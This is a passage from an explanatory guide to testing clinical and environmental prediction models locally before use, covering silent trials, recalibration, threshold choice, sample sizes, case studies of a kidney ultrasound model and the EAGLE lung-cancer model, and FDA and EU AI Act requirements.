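1. Confirm that the devices, software versions and data feeds match what the model expects.
2. Label a random sample of local cases.
3. Check the ranking, the calibration and the results for each important subgroup.
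4. Recalibrate the model or reset its threshold if necessary.
5. Run a silent trial, in which the model works on live data but nobody who treats the patients sees its output.
6. Compare the results with limits that the site wrote down before the trial.
7. List the changes that will require a new test.

### A kidney model and the wrong file format

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed and will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. When the team ran it silently on new patients at their hospital in Toronto from August to December 2020, its AUC was 0.50, and it classified all 523 kidneys as obstructed.

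The model failed mainly because the new images were PNGs, while the original ones were JPEGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before passing them to the model, the AUC rose to 0.84, or 0.85 with each patient's age and the side of the kidney included. The team had suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before (35 weeks old on average, compared with 61), and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. But adding age and side without converting the images raised the AUC only to 0.51.

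They had found this repair by trying several on the same patients, so they needed fresh data to confirm it. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUC was 0.91 with age and side and 0.92 without them.

A hospital can look for such faults before it labels any data. It can ask the supplier for a few test cases with their expected outputs and run them through the local system. It should also compare the format, resolution and brightness of its own images with those of the training images. Plotting the model's outputs for a week of patients can also reveal obvious faults, such as a model that flags every patient.

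### Checking the local sample

The hospital should draw the sample at random from all the cases that would reach the model, including poor scans and unusual patients. The people who label it should not see the model's output. If the AUC is much lower than the supplier reported, a new threshold won't solve the problem, and the hospital needs to find the cause first. If the AUC is close to the reported value but the probabilities are too high or too low, recalibration may be enough.

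Subgroup results need a count of positive cases beside them. In the second Toronto trial, the model caught at least 95% of obstructed kidneys in every subgroup that had any. But only six of those kidneys belonged to girls, and catching six out of six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%. The 75 obstructed kidneys also came from just 28 patients, many of whom had several scans, so they carry less information than 75 separate patients would. (The paper says that specificity was above 50% in every subgroup, but its table gives 48% for patients with swelling on the left.)

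### Resetting a threshold

Suppose a model flags patients whose predicted risk is at least 13%, a cut-off chosen at the development hospital to catch 80% of cases. The new hospital has the same share of sick patients, 10%, but its scanner multiplies the odds in every prediction by four. The order of the patients doesn't change, so the AUC is 0.92 at both hospitals. For every 1,000 patients:

| | Development hospital, cut-off 13% | New hospital, cut-off 13% | New hospital, cut-off 38% |
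| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sick patients flagged, out of 100 | 80 | 94 | 80 |
| Healthy patients flagged, out of 900 | 111 | 289 | 111 |
| Total alerts | 191 | 383 | 191 |

With the old cut-off, the new hospital gets twice as many alerts. The team there labels a local sample, finds that 80% of sick patients score 38% or more, and moves the cut-off to 38%.

Recalibration would lead to the same decisions. A common method fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to the local sample:

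corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × original log-odds.

Here *b* is 1 and *a* is −log 4, which divides the odds by four and turns a prediction of 38% back into 13%. The hospital can then keep its old cut-off. Recalibration is the better choice if doctors see the probabilities, because changing only the cut-off would leave those probabilities wrong. Recalibration also suits a cut-off that reflects a judgement about harm, such as accepting nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, since that judgement shouldn't change with the scanner.

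### Fifty positive cases or five hundred

A cut-off that catches 80% of the sick patients in a sample may catch more or fewer of those who come later. The table shows where 95% of results would fall in the example above, assuming that the log-odds follow a bell curve in both the sick and the healthy:

| | 50 positive cases | 500 positive cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New cut-off | 23% to 59% | 32% to 44% |
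| Share of later cases caught | 66% to 88% | 76% to 83% |
| Alerts per 1,000 patients | 118 to 279 | 165 to 218 |

A hospital that tests a model on 50 positive cases might believe the model misses a fifth of sick patients when it actually misses a third. Finding 500 positive cases would mean labelling about 5,000 patients, which few hospitals can do for one model.

Fixing *b* at 1 and estimating only *a* needs less data because it uses the healthy patients as well as the sick ones. A sample of 500 patients, 50 of them sick, would put the equivalent cut-off between about 29% and 47%. The method assumes that the new site shifts all the log-odds by the same amount. If the scanner affects faint disease more than obvious disease, the estimated cut-off will be wrong, even if its range is narrow.

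The Toronto model shows why the threshold needs its own check even when the AUC is good. The team had chosen a threshold for 90% sensitivity. In the second silent trial, it gave 97% sensitivity but only 54% specificity, with about four false alarms for every correct one. A higher threshold would have avoided some of the false alarms and still met the sensitivity target.

### A lung cancer model in a silent trial

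The most detailed recent example is EAGLE, a model that predicts from an ordinary stained slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the gene *EGFR*. Patients with the mutation need different drugs. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer biomarker*, detection, fine-tuned the foundation model Prov-GigaPath on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The AUC was 0.847 on other slides from that hospital and 0.870 over all the external ones:

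| Source of the slides | Scans | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai, Philips scanner | 294 | 0.870 |
| Mount Sinai, Aperio scanner | 241 | 0.877 |
| Mount Sinai, Pramana scanner | 259 | 0.884 |
| The Cancer Genome Atlas | 519 | 0.860 |
| Technical University of Munich | 76 | 0.808 |
| Sahlgrenska University Hospital, Gothenburg | 95 | 0.772 |

The pooled figure covers 1,484 scans but fewer than 1,000 slides, because it includes repeat scans. More than half of the scans are from Mount Sinai, so 0.870 mostly describes that hospital and the archive. The 0.772 is more relevant to a pathologist in Gothenburg, but it is uncertain. If a fifth of the 95 tumours had the mutation, the margin of error would be about 0.13 either way. Gothenburg was the only one of the three external hospitals with a Hamamatsu scanner, so the scanner could explain some of the difference.

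For 224 Mount Sinai slides scanned on all three scanners, the correlation between scores was 0.935 for Aperio and Pramana, but only 0.828 for Philips and Aperio and 0.832 for Philips and Pramana. Campanella and colleagues interpret this as robustness. The nearly equal AUCs support that interpretation for ranking, but a correlation can't show whether a threshold will transfer. If one scanner's scores were all exactly half of another's, the correlation between them would be 1. The number of slides that cross the threshold on each scanner would have been more useful.

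The planned use depends heavily on thresholds. The hospital already runs a rapid genetic test, which uses up tissue that a fuller sequencing test may need later. Under the new scheme, a very low EAGLE score counts as negative and a very high one as positive, and only tumours in between get the rapid test. The team first tried this on 374 earlier samples and chose three pairs of thresholds. They then ran the model silently on 197 samples from May to August 2024, with the sequencing results as the correct answers:

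| Thresholds | Rapid tests avoided, earlier samples | Rapid tests avoided, silent trial | Negative results that were correct, silent trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.004 and 0.999 | 25% | 18% | 97.1% |
| 0.023 and 0.997 | 39% | 37% | 97.0% |
| 0.038 and 0.995 | 43% | 43% | 96.3% |

The AUC in the trial was 0.890, close to the 0.896 on the earlier samples. The rapid test alone had given correct negative results 95.4% of the time in past use. The team concludes that the new scheme is no worse, and the averages are consistent with this. But for the last pair of thresholds, the 95% interval for correct negatives is 93.0% to 99.2%, so a trial of this size can't rule out a small loss.

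Two features of the trial are worth copying. The team chose the thresholds on one group of patients and tested them on another, and they limited the trial to samples from the original lung tumour because the AUC for samples from metastases was only about 0.75. The silent run also tested the live system, and EAGLE's results were ready in a median of 44 minutes, compared with about two days for the rapid test.

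The trial took place at the hospital that had supplied the training data, so it is good evidence about later patients there but much weaker evidence about a new hospital. It did include one real change, since it used the first sections cut from each tissue block, while the training slides were the last. A laboratory elsewhere would still need to choose its own thresholds, particularly because a cut-off of 0.004 leaves little room for the scores to shift.

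### Deciding, and when to test again

The limits should cover missed cases, the number of alerts, cases where the model gives no output, and any subgroup where failure would be serious. As in a stress test, they should also allow for the margin of error. If the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 75%, catching 40 of 50 cases doesn't show that the model meets the requirement (95% interval 66% to 90%), but catching 400 of 500 does (76% to 83%). A silent trial should therefore run until it has enough positive cases, however long that takes. A hospital that can't wait could begin with restricted use, in which staff continue their usual checks on every patient.

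Test results should include poor scans. When Campanella and colleagues removed the archive slides with the most severe defects, the AUC rose from 0.860 to 0.918. A hospital may reasonably refuse to run the model on such slides, but it should then report how many patients get no result from the model.

A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the alerts, so the hospital still has to watch what happens after it turns them on. It should repeat at least part of the test after any of these changes:

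- a new scanner, or new software on an existing one, such as an update to a mammography machine
- a new version of the model or of the program that prepares its inputs
- a change in staining, test ordering or the definition of the disease
- a new group of patients, such as those from a clinic that has just joined the hospital
- a sudden change in the share of cases the model flags

### Checking a map with a probability sample

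To test a map locally, people label a probability sample of points from better images or on the ground. *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2014) recommends estimating the area of each class from these reference labels, with confidence intervals. Counting the map's pixels is unreliable because the areas wrongly included in a class rarely cancel out those wrongly excluded.

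Suppose a model marks 100 km² of a 1,000 km² district as cropland. A team checks random points in each part of the map:

| Map class | Mapped area | Points checked | Points that are cropland | Estimated cropland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cropland | 100 km² | 100 | 80 | 80 km² |
| Other land | 900 km² | 300 | 18 | 54 km² |

The best estimate of the cropland area is 134 km², with a margin of error of about 25 km². The map is correct for 93% of the district but shows only 60% of the cropland. If an agency used the mapped 100 km² to forecast the harvest, its forecast would be about a quarter too low.

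About 90% of the variance in this estimate comes from the "other land" points because each one represents a much larger area. *Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling* (2012) points out that putting most of the sample in the mapped class of interest helps measure that class's accuracy but isn't necessarily a good way to estimate its area. The team should decide whether it needs to measure accuracy or area before choosing the points.

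Olofsson and colleagues also advise checking the reference labels for errors. If the labellers mistook 2% of the non-cropland outside the mapped fields for crops, the estimate would rise by about 17 km², and adding more points would not reduce that error. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025), from the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, gives newer guidance. Before any of this, the team should confirm that its images are in the format the model expects. For Sentinel-2 images, this includes checking for the offset introduced in 2022.

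### Labelling before automating a camera trap

A wildlife team can run a silent trial by letting the model sort a month of pictures while people continue to sort them by hand. The team can then automate sorting for the species that the model handles well and keep checking the others.

The team needs to check a fairly large random sample of the pictures that the model marks as empty. If they check 300 and find no animals, up to 1% of the pictures marked as empty could still contain one, or up to 100 in every 10,000 discarded. This calculation assumes that the 300 pictures are independent. If they came from only 60 bursts, the limit would be closer to 5%, so it is better to take one picture from each burst. The team should repeat the check when the season changes or someone moves the camera, since StreamTrap showed that a model's accuracy at one camera can change over a few months.

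### What regulators require in late 2026

American rules concentrate on the manufacturer. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), lets a company seek advance approval for changes to a model. The plan should describe the changes, how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The company can then make those changes without new submissions. A hospital should ask whether its supplier has such a plan and whether it covers local recalibration, because an update under the plan is a reason to repeat the local test.

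The FDA has gone less far on how devices perform after sale. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how people measure devices in real use and what should trigger a closer look. It acknowledged that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks, the main evidence for many devices, are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. Comments closed on 1 December 2025, and the document states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that also covers monitoring. The discussion paper isn't guidance either, but it mentions "shadow deployment" (a silent trial) as one possible form of evidence, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). None of these documents requires a hospital to test a model locally.

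Under the European Union's AI Act, the training, validation and test data for a high-risk system must reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will work, as the European Commission's *Article 10* explains. A developer that trains and tests on data from that setting is presumed to have met this requirement, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*. The requirement applies to the developer's data, so it does not replace a hospital's own test.

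These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

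Older products may stay exempt for longer. Under the high-risk rules, a system on the market before its compliance date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing medical device law gives equal protection and can limit the Act's requirements. Most camera-trap classifiers and crop maps will probably fall outside the high-risk categories, so local testing will be left to their users.
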